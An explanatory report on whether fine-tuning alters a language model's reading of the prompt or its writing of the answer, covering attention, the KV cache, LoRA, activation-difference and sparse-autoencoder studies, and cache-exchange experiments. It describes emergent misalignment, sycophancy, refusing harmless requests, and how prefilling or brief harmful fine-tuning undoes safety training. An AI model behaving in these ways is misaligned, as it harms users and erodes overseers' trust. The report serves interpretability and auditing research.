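# Where fine-tuning changes a language model's behaviour: in reading the prompt or in writing the answer

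## How a chat model reads a prompt and writes an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation and special markers) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Chat models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 are language models that their developers have trained further to answer a user's messages. Anyone who has a model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes) can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their choosing. In this report, the *original model* is the model before the fine-tuning under study, usually already a chat model, and the *fine-tuned model* is the model after it.

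Fine-tuning often changes a model's behaviour on topics the dataset doesn't cover. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, to give wrong answers to questions about personal finance. When they then sent it a message from a user who complained of boredom and didn't mention money, the model recommended cryptocurrency as a way to make money quickly. Another language model rated its answers to a set of general questions for alignment, and they averaged 40.8 out of 100.

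Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first described it in a February 2025 preprint and published the fuller study, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. In one reply printed in the *Nature* article, the model suggests a hitman to a user who is tired of her husband. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it. Other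 groups have since produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%.

The model processes the whole prompt before it produces the first word of its answer to the bored user, so the bad advice could originate at either stage, or at both. Fine-tuning may have changed what the model computes from the prompt, in which case the harmful tendency is there before the answer begins. Or the model may process the prompt much as it did before fine-tuning, and compute differently only while it chooses the words of the answer. Loos and Eberle (2026) asked roughly this question in *KV-Cache Patching* and found that the origin varies with the type of behaviour. How to test this depends on what happens inside the model between the user's message and the reply.

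### From the user's message to the first word

Before the model reads a user's message, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of tokens that marks where each turn starts and whose turn it is. With Qwen2.5, the sequence begins with a marker that opens a turn, the word "system" and a line break. The system prompt follows, and by default it identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud. A marker closes that turn, and a new opening marker, the word "user" and a line break introduce the message. Everything before the message is the *prefix*. After the message, the template adds a closing marker, a line break, an opening marker, the word "assistant" and another line break. These tokens are the *assistant header* (Zhao and colleagues call it the postfix), and the final line break is the *last prompt token*.

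The details differ between models. Llama 3.1 uses different markers, and its default system prompt consists of two dates. Qwen3-8B has no default system prompt, so its prefix is only the few tokens that open the user's turn. Within one model, though, the template tokens are the same in every conversation that uses the default settings, in training and afterwards, and only the message between them varies.

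The model processes all the prompt tokens in one parallel pass, called the *prefill*. Each token starts as a vector of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B) that each add something to it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. The two main parts of a layer are a small network called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately, and attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens.

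Attention works as follows. Write $h_i$ for the vector of the token at position $i$ as it enters the attention part of a layer. Each attention head, one of several that work side by side in the layer, multiplies this vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q h_i, \qquad k_i = W_K h_i, \qquad v_i = W_V h_i$$

The head's output for the token at position $t$ is then

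$$o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i, \qquad a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In words: the head compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Suppose there are three tokens and the scores, after division by $\sqrt{d}$, are 2, 0 and 0. The weights come out at about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of what the head passes on is the value of the first token.

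The sum in the formula runs only over positions up to $t$, so a token's activations cannot depend on later tokens. The activations of the prefix are therefore the same whatever the user goes on to ask, and any harmful tendency that fine-tuning put there would be present for every question. The current token supplies the query, while earlier tokens supply only keys and values, so once the model has processed a token, no later step uses its query.

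Serving software takes advantage of this by storing the keys and values of all earlier tokens, at every layer, in the *KV cache*. *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives the cache's size as $2Ld\,h_{kv}/h$ numbers per token, where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is now the width of the model's main vectors, and $h_{kv}/h$ is the ratio of key-value heads to attention heads. For Llama-3.1-8B, this comes to 65,536 numbers per token.

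Prefill ends with two products, as Jin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse*, describe it: the cache for the whole prompt and the first token of the answer. After that comes *decoding*, one token at a time. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefillShare*, write a decoding step as

$$(y_t, \Delta C) = F_\theta(y_{t-1}, C)$$

The model with weights $\theta$ takes the most recent answer token $y_{t-1}$ and the cache $C$. At each layer, it computes a query, key and value for that token and uses the query to attend to the cache. It then produces the next token $y_t$ and adds the new keys and values, $\Delta C$, to the cache. The model repeats these steps until it produces an end-of-turn token.

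### The only internal route from earlier tokens to later ones

In a standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of these models, the MLPs and the normalisation steps act on each position separately. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, and attention gets at earlier positions only through their keys and values. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, turned this into a theorem and checked it in the proof assistant Lean. For a single head, suppose that a small change at an earlier position $s$ shifts the key there by $\delta k_s$ and the value by $\delta v_s$. The head's output at position $t$ then shifts by

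$$\delta o_t = a_{ts}\, W_O \left[ \delta v_s + \frac{q_t \cdot \delta k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\,(v_s - \bar{o}_t) \right]$$

where $\bar{o}_t$ is the weighted average of the values before multiplication by $W_O$. The first term in the bracket is the effect through the value, since a changed token passes on something different. The other term is the effect through the key: a changed token draws more or less attention than before. Both carry the factor $a_{ts}$, so if the attention weight is zero, the small change has no effect. Xu and colleagues extended the result through all the layers and proved that the effect is zero whenever no chain of attention leads from one position to the other.

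Fine-tuning can change how a model processes earlier tokens, but within the network that processing affects the next token only through the contents of the cache. The text is another route, outside the network, because each answer token becomes the input of the next step. A model that has already written the first half of a sentence about cryptocurrency will tend to finish it, whatever its cache holds.

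A head's layer also limits what it can read from the cache. A head in layer 3 can use only what earlier tokens' vectors contain at layer 3, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. It cannot use what higher layers compute about those tokens.

Some newer models do not fit this description exactly. In Qwen3.5-4B, 24 of the 32 attention layers use a variant called linear attention. These layers keep a fixed-size running state that summarises everything so far, along with a short record of the last few inputs, instead of separate keys and values for each token. The state serves the same purpose as the cache, and Loos and Eberle treated it as part of the cache in their experiments.

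### The last prompt token

The model stores keys and values for every prompt token in a cache and can use them when it processes later answer tokens. For most prompt tokens, only these keys and values affect the answer. The software ignores the top layer's output at those positions because it would only predict a token that the prompt already contains. For the last prompt token, the model also converts the top layer's output into probabilities for the first token of the answer.

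Reading the prompt and writing the answer overlap at one token, the line break after the word "assistant". When the model processes this token, it finishes reading the prompt and produces the first word of its answer in the same computation.

This is a problem when one model reads the prompt and another writes the answer. Loos and Eberle therefore ran both models on the last prompt token. The reading model supplied that token's keys and values, as it had for the rest of the cache, and the writing model produced the first answer token. They also ran a version in which the reading model stopped one token earlier and the writing model alone processed the last prompt token. A claim that some behaviour "is in the prompt" is incomplete unless it is clear which of these set-ups it refers to.

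### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning adjusts the weight matrices in many small steps, each of which makes the example answers in the dataset a little more probable. In full fine-tuning every weight can change. A cheaper and very common method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original matrix $W$ alone and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

$B$ is a tall, narrow matrix, $A$ is a short, wide one and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. The width of $B$ is the rank. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 32, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 262,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in $W$. Since the addition is separate from the original weights, a researcher can switch it on for some tokens and off for others. Loos and Eberle used LoRA at rank 32 for their main experiments. Their original and fine-tuned models had the same tokens, template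 and cache layout, so each could use the other's cache.

Training usually scores the model only on the answer. If $y_t$ is the answer token at step $t$, the quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{answer}} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \text{prompt},\, y_{<t})$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for leaving the prompt tokens out of the sum: the model should learn to respond, and training it to predict the user's question would waste effort and encourage it to memorise prompts. Leaving these tokens out does not imply that this sort of fine-tuning changes only how a model writes and not how it reads.

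For one thing, the probability of an answer token depends on the keys and values of the prompt. Training works by computing the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to lower the loss, and the gradient for the key matrix of a head is a sum over all positions:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_K} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{prompt and answer}} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial k_i}\, h_i^{\top}$$

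A prompt position drops out of this sum only if attention carries nothing from it to the answer. *EKLAV* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes the same effect for a passage of reasoning that the loss does not score. Later answer tokens still attend to the passage, so the loss on the answer sends a gradient back through it. Training can therefore lower the loss by changing how the model represents the words "You are a helpful assistant" in the prompt, even though the loss does not score those words.

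The other reason is that the model uses the same matrices at every position. Even if one blocked the gradient at every prompt position, the updates made for the answer tokens would still change $W_K$ and $W_V$, and therefore the keys and values of the prompt. Keeping the reading fixed takes a special arrangement. Woo and colleagues, who wanted several specialised models to share one cache for speed, had to keep two copies of the network. They froze the copy that did the prefill, treated its cache as a constant, and trained only the copy that did the decoding.

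Ordinary fine-tuning therefore changes the cache too. Jin and colleagues observe that models fine-tuned from the same starting point can have very different keys and values for identical prompts. The loss does not determine whether the new behaviour depends on those differences. Zhao and colleagues point out that training specifies the desired output but not which parts of the context the model should use to produce it. A model that learns to give bad financial advice could tie that behaviour to financial questions, to template tokens that appear before every question, or to writing an answer at all, and only experiments can show which.

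### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a researcher runs both models on the bored user's message and finds that their activations differ at the last prompt token. The difference is *visible* at that position, as expected when the weights differ, but this doesn't establish that it affects the answer. That remains true even if a probe, a small classifier trained on such activations, might predict whether the answer will be harmful. Xu and colleagues studied prompts in which real software had inserted passages such as a user's query or a retrieved document. Attention drew on every inserted passage at least a little, but 12–14% of the passages had no discernible effect on the output.

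A stronger claim is that the difference is *sufficient*, meaning that it produces the behaviour by itself. Testing this requires an intervention. The standard one is *patching*, which means replacing some of the internal values in one run of a model with values from another run and observing the output. Most earlier work patched between runs of one model on two different inputs, but here the runs use two models on the same input. The fine-tuned model processes the prompt, and the original model then writes the answer using the fine-tuned model's cache. If the bored user again gets cryptocurrency tips, the fine-tuned model's cache is sufficient for the behaviour.

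The reverse experiment tests whether the fine-tuned model relies on its own cache. The original model processes the prompt and the fine-tuned model writes the answer. If the bad advice disappears, the fine-tuned model needed its own cache to produce it. Loos and Eberle compare the two directions to what interpretability researchers call denoising and noising. They also point out that swapping a cache between two identical models would change nothing, so any effect must come from the difference between the models.

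The two tests can disagree. If a prompt contains the same fact twice, deleting either copy leaves the answer unchanged, although each copy is enough to produce it. Xu and colleagues found that methods which judge a passage by deleting it fail for this reason. On duplicated content, deletion scored between 54.0 and 68.8 on a measure where guessing scores 50. Fine-tuning can create the same redundancy by putting the behaviour both in the cache and in how the new weights write. The cache is then enough to produce the behaviour, but the fine-tuned model does not need it. The cache can also be necessary without being enough. If it carries a signal that only the fine-tuned weights turn into bad advice, the original model behaves well with the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model behaves well without it.

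The test for reliance can also mislead, because a cache computed by other weights can break the model. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train a model to write from such a cache. When Woo and colleagues replaced more and more of a fine-tuned model's cache with the pretrained model's, its accuracy on school mathematics problems declined and eventually collapsed. So when a behaviour vanishes after such a swap, this is evidence of reliance only if the model still writes sensible text. Loos and Eberle checked for this by having another language model grade the fluency of a subset of the answers, and by scanning all the answers for repetition loops.

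## Comparing the original and fine-tuned models on the same text

Researchers can see what fine-tuning changed by giving the original and fine-tuned models the same tokens and comparing what each computes. If each model writes its own answer, the answers soon diverge, and the models are then also responding to different text. When the text is the same, every difference comes from the weights. Researchers have compared the activations at each token and the probabilities the two models give to the next token.

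### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic changes a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the topic. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method for reading this change, which they call the Activation Difference Lens. They took 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and ran both models on them. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's for each of the first five tokens, and then averaged over the samples:

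$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \left( h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j(x) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x) \right)$$

Here $j$ is the position in the text and $N$ is the number of samples. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual samples and leaves what fine-tuning adds to all of them.

The researchers turned the five resulting difference vectors into words in three ways. First, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a vector as if the vector were a top-layer activation, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Second, they used Patchscope, which uses a prompt in which several words each appear twice with an arrow between them, followed by a placeholder. They put a scaled copy of the difference vector in the placeholder's position and recorded which token the model predicted next. Third, they steered the fine-tuned model by adding the vector to every token,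 at the highest strength that still gave coherent text, while the model answered 20 everyday requests.

One of their test models was a Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Patchscope's top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling your returns.

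They tested 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some showed emergent misalignment, and some had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game. One had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences from another model. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic.

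To test how useful these results are to an auditor, an agent based on GPT-5 used them to try to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where a 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general topic. With the activation results and five prompts to send to both models, the agent scored at least 2 for 91% of the models and at least 4 for 30%. An agent that could only chat with the models, using up to 50 prompts, reached those scores for 39% and 1%. With the activation results and no prompts, the agent still scored at least 2 for 82% of the models.

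The researchers suspect overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a theme, so the model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. To test this, they ran both models on the same text and replaced one component of the fine-tuned model's activations, the component along the difference vector, with the original model's:

$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{fine-tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\lVert \bar{\delta} \rVert^2}$$

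On the fine-tuning data, predictions got worse in all three models tested. On ordinary web text, predictions improved in a Qwen3 model and a Llama 3.2 model, as the overfitting account implies. In Gemma 3 1B they got slightly worse, but by about as much as when the researchers replaced the component along an arbitrary direction.

The trace also depends on how the model was fine-tuned. When the researchers added one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents, the trace became much weaker. When they used as many web texts as fine-tuning documents, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2. Broad chat training left little or no trace. The method therefore suits the narrowly fine-tuned models in most experiments on emergent misalignment, but we can conclude little from finding no trace in a model whose developers used mixed data.

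These differences arise early as the model reads a text. At the fifth token, it has not yet seen a question. The traces continued up to the 128th token, but later positions generally carried less information.

### Positions within a chat prompt

The web texts had no chat template, but *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared models on full chat prompts, with the short system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The researchers gave the describing model the difference between the activations of the two models being compared, at one token, and checked whether the description revealed what the fine-tuning had been for.

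Their main test models were again ones that had learned to hide a secret word, 20 for each of four original models. They first measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations. They scaled the two models' activations to the same length, took the mean squared difference, and divided it by the variance of the original model's activations across neutral prompts. A shift of 1 is therefore as large as the typical spread between unrelated prompts. They took measurements at four points inside the user's message: a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and at its last token. The medians were:

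| Original model | Prompts about the secret-word game | Neutral prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | 0.088 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | 0.097 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | 0.101 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | 0.177 | 4.1 |

Fine-tuning thus changed how these models read every message, but it changed the reading of relevant messages roughly three to five times as much.

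The shifts were larger inside the user's message but easier to interpret in the prefix, which comes before it. Using only neutral prompts, Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked for the secret word in descriptions of the difference at each token, and found it most often in the prefix. The best positions were the template tokens around the system prompt in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, and those that open the user's turn in Gemma-3-27B. Inside the message, the hit rates for individual models were mostly below 30%. Because the prefix activations are the same for every question, the descriptions at a given prefix token revealed a model's secret word either almost every time or almost never.

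The assistant header was the least informative part of the prompt, which may be partly due to the tool. In a separate experiment on only the original models, the researchers combined activations from different words (as in "king − man + woman") and asked for a description of the result. At the token for the assistant's role name, the descriptions mentioned none of the words for any model. At the final line break, only Llama-3.3-70B gave usable descriptions. A poor result at the header is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning changed little there.

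The older method, the Activation Difference Lens, still worked better for emergent misalignment. On three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an auditing agent averaged 3.55 out of 5 with the lens, 2.67 with the natural language autoencoder, and 1.80 when it could only send the models five prompts. The autoencoder's descriptions tended to begin with a text's genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the topic only briefly. The agent often mistook the genre for the main finding.

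### Chat-specific features on template tokens

Other researchers break activations down into features before comparing them. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction is a *feature* (many papers call it a latent), and many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm or legal language.

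A crosscoder applies the same idea to two models at once. It learns one dictionary for both, but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction in the original model has a length near zero, the feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, comparing the pretrained model with the developer's own chat-tuned version.

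They found that the usual training method exaggerates the differences between the models. It penalises the length of each direction, which can push a direction to zero in the pretrained model even when the feature is active there. It can also record one concept as two separate features. A method that keeps only the most active features in each batch of text largely avoided both problems. Most of the features it labelled as chat-only were indeed specific to the chat model. Some responded to false statements by the user, others to questions about the model's own feelings, and several to different reasons for refusing a request.

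Of these chat-only features, 40% were active mainly on template tokens. To find out whether this mattered for the output, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. At the middle layer, they used the chat model's activations for the template tokens and the pretrained model's activations for all other tokens:

$$h^{\text{hybrid}}_i = \begin{cases} h^{\text{chat}}_i & \text{if token } i \text{ is a template token} \\ h^{\text{pretrained}}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

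They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and compared the predictions with those of the real chat model on 512 conversations. They measured the difference using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It averaged 0.239 over whole answers and 0.507 over the second to tenth answer tokens. This hybrid did at least as well as another, in which the researchers started from the pretrained activations everywhere and added the most chat-specific half of their selected features. Adding those features had cut the divergence on the early answer tokens by 50%.

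So the template tokens carry a large part of the difference between a chat model and its pretrained version, though a good deal of it lies elsewhere. The experiment replaced all template tokens together, so it doesn't separate the effect of the prefix from that of the assistant header. It also measures how closely the predictions match overall, and a particular behaviour could depend on the template more or less than the average does. A later section describes tests of individual behaviours that patch template tokens in misaligned models.

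### Features in misaligned models

Several groups have used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after they become misaligned, but they measured feature activity at different tokens. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and averaged each feature's activity over the whole prompt. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. They then steered the models with each one and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

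The most powerful of the ten features corresponds to a toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. The key features increased consistently enough to separate the study's misaligned models from its aligned ones, even when Wang and colleagues averaged over the tokens of just one prompt.

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, repeated this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. It compared activations only at the last prompt token, because they contain a lot of information about the coming answer. In Llama, the features that became more active included one for the kind of "evil" character that users request in jailbreak prompts and another for psychological manipulation.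 In Qwen, they included features for sarcasm and fictional villains. Removing ten relevant features at a single layer in each model substantially reduced the rate of misaligned answers, but not to zero.

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, describes features that became less active in the misaligned GPT-4o models. The feature whose activity fell most is typical of plain explanatory writing. In conversations, it is most active on the last token of the assistant header, where it is more active than any other feature in the dictionary. Strengthening it again reduced the share of misaligned answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models, and the answers remained coherent. However, weakening such features in the original model made it misaligned only to a limited extent.

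This feature is the clearest link in these studies between misalignment and a particular template token, but the link is indirect. The feature is also slightly active on some words of the system prompt and the user's message, and on many tokens of the answer. The steering added the feature at every token, so the experiment does not show that the loss of activity at the header made the answers harmful.

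### Next-token predictions along the answer

Activations can differ without any effect on the output, so another line of work compares the models' predictions directly. Both models process the same prompt $x$ and the same answer $y$. At each position $k$ in the answer, the KL divergence between their predictions is

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{p(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{q(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

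where $p$ and $q$ are the two models' probabilities and the sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose that one model begins its answer with "I" 90% of the time and with "Sure" 10% of the time, while the other is split evenly. With natural logarithms, the divergence at the first answer token is then about 0.37. If the text continues "I cannot", both models may be almost certain that a refusal follows, and the divergence drops close to zero.

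Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, applied this measure to safety training. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. Then they compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions, token by token, on those answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few answer tokens than over later ones. They called this pattern *shallow safety alignment*, meaning that training had mostly taught the models to open with a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Lin and colleagues had already described a similar pattern in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023).

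Two further experiments fit this explanation. When Qi and colleagues forced the pretrained Llama model to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though the model had no safety training. When they gave the chat models the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than 50%. Low divergence late in a harmful answer means that the chat model continues from that point much as the pretrained model would.

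This is unsurprising given how these models are trained. People who write example answers don't normally begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever writes a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

Harmful fine-tuning undoes safety training mainly at the start of the answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of test requests that received harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. On the fine-tuned model's own answers, it again diverged most from the original chat model at the first few tokens. Tokens in those positions also had the highest loss at the start of training, and so produced the largest gradients.

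The pattern also appears with ordinary user requests. Minder and colleagues compared the Gemma 2 2B chat model with a version of it that used the pretrained model's activations at the middle layer. The divergence between the two was more than three times as high over the second to tenth answer tokens as over the whole answer.

These results describe models from 2023 and 2024, and later training recipes have produced other patterns. Qi and colleagues also trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which increased the divergence at later tokens. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, worked with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before the final answer. They used reinforcement learning to reward the models for recognising harmful intent in their reasoning, as well as for a safe and consistent answer. The divergence from the model before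 this training stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts and low on general prompts. Some of the divergence could come from wording, since the training also taught a fixed pattern of reasoning (assess the request, identify the intent, justify the judgement, refuse and suggest something else), and KL divergence includes changes in phrasing as well as changes in judgement.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, found a third pattern. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to begin every turn with a short assessment of the user's intent, then state a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and then reply. They compared the models before and after this training, using the same instructions. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and gradually vanished during the reply. Both versions also differed, from the first token to the last, from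 the ordinary model without these instructions. That gap includes the effect of the prompt, so only the first comparison isolates the effect of training.

The difference between the models fades during the reply because, once "refuse" is part of the text, the original model also continues with a refusal. When Ma and colleagues replaced the decision with its opposite, safe replies became unsafe and unsafe replies became safe. The reply therefore depends on how fine-tuning changed the decision, even at tokens where the two models' predictions hardly differ. A divergence curve compares the models' next-token predictions given the same preceding text, so it leaves out effects of fine-tuning that reach later tokens through that text.

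### The first answer token

Part of the difference in the answer arises while the model is reading the prompt, because it computes the probabilities for the first answer token at the last prompt token. If safety training has made a model more likely to open with "I" than with "Sure", the model has computed that preference by the time it finishes reading the prompt (prefill).

Minder and colleagues allowed for this by leaving the first answer token out of their averages. The last prompt token is a template token, so their hybrid model already had the chat model's activation there, and its predictions for the first answer token would have been almost identical to the real chat model's. Including that token would have made the template tokens look more important than they were for the rest of the answer.

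Shallow safety alignment affects both reading and writing. The divergence at the first answer token arises in prefill, and the divergence at the next few tokens arises in decoding. Knowing where the divergence appears does not settle where the change comes from. At the last prompt token, the fine-tuned model might differ because it attends to altered keys and values from earlier tokens, or because its new weights process that token differently. The same is true at every answer token, so a high divergence at the fifth could come from altered keys and values at earlier positions.

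### From differences to causes

The largest differences are often not the ones that matter most for a behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tested this on a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They selected 100 features whose activity differed most between this model and an aligned one. They selected another 100 by attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a given answer. For a feature with direction $d_i$ and a prompt token $t$, the estimate is

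$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

where $a_t$ is the activation, $\bar{a}$ is its average over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer. The score is high when a feature is unusually active and when more of it would make the answer more probable. The researchers averaged it over all prompt tokens and took the difference between misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts. When they then steered with the features, the attribution list contained more that could increase or reduce misalignment than the list of largest differences did, and the average effect was larger. They expect activation differences to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which changes many behaviours at once.

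Some differences also appear in models without the unwanted behaviour. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, the ten features chosen for Llama also rose surprisingly strongly in a version fine-tuned on good medical advice, though less than in the misaligned version. A behaviour can also persist when its most visible trace weakens. When Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues mixed web text into the training data, the traces on unrelated text weakened considerably in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, but the models' belief in the false facts declined much less, so maintaining that belief did not require traces as strong as the original ones.

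Steering gives causal evidence that a feature can change the behaviour when a researcher adds it at every token. It does not show whether, in ordinary use, the fine-tuned model depends on the feature in the prefix, at the last prompt token or only while it writes. The comparisons in this section locate many differences between the models but cannot establish which of them produces the behaviour, which requires an intervention such as exchanging the two models' KV caches.

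## Exchanging the KV cache between the original and fine-tuned models

In October 2026, Loos and Eberle published the most direct test so far of where fine-tuned behaviour comes from. One model reads the prompt, and the other writes the answer using its own weights and the first model's KV cache.

The original model generated answers using the fine-tuned model's cache, to test whether that cache is enough to produce the fine-tuned behaviour. The fine-tuned model also generated answers using the original model's cache, to test whether it relies on its own.

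### How much of the cache to exchange

In each direction, Loos and Eberle tried three levels of exchange:

- **Prompt without its last token.** The writing model processes the last prompt token itself, along with every answer token.
- **Whole prompt.** The reading model also supplies the keys and values of the last prompt token.
- **Whole sequence.** The reading model supplies keys and values for the answer too. The writing model still chooses each answer token. The reading model then processes that token, and its keys and values go into the cache before the next step.

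Adding the last prompt token to the exchange does not affect the first answer token. In both prompt-only set-ups, the writing model computes the probabilities for the first answer token with its own weights, before any exchange of the last prompt token's keys and values. Any difference in behaviour between the two set-ups must come from later answer tokens, which attend to the last prompt token and get different keys and values from it.

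### The models and the tasks

Loos and Eberle fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 12 tasks each. They sorted the tasks into capabilities, dispositions and conventions about the form of an answer.

The four conventions are answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when the prompt asks only for a final number. For the first three, the researchers took the same 3,000 general instructions and translated the answers, lowercased them, or replaced them with refusals. For the last, they used 4,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions.

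Three of the four dispositions are forms of emergent misalignment, each produced by training on one kind of harmful advice: bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips on extreme sports. The test questions for these were open-ended and went beyond those fields. The fourth disposition is sycophancy, produced by training on 7,000 conversations in which the assistant agreed with whatever the user claimed about geography, true or false. The model was then tested on whether it would also endorse false claims about other subjects.

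The capabilities depend on knowledge that the prompt does not supply. In one task, the model turns lines of a shipping manifest into JSON records. The key names, unit conversions and codes follow a house style that appears only in the training data. In another task, semantic parsing, it turns English requests into nested trees of labels. The labels cover 117 intents and 77 slots, which also appear only in the training data. The other two tasks are transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols.

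Each task had 43 to 150 test prompts, and the models answered each prompt 20 times. Programs scored the conventions and capabilities, and another language model judged the dispositions. An answer counted as misaligned if the judge rated it at least 4 out of 5 for "evil".

### What moved with the cache

Conventions mostly moved with the cache. When the original model wrote with a cache from the model trained on German answers, it answered English questions in German. Lower case in Qwen2.5 transferred least, levelling off at about 48% of answers. In the other direction, the fine-tuned model lost most conventions when it wrote with the original model's cache. Step-by-step reasoning in Llama survived, but this is weak evidence about the fine-tuning because the original Llama model already reasons this way fairly often.

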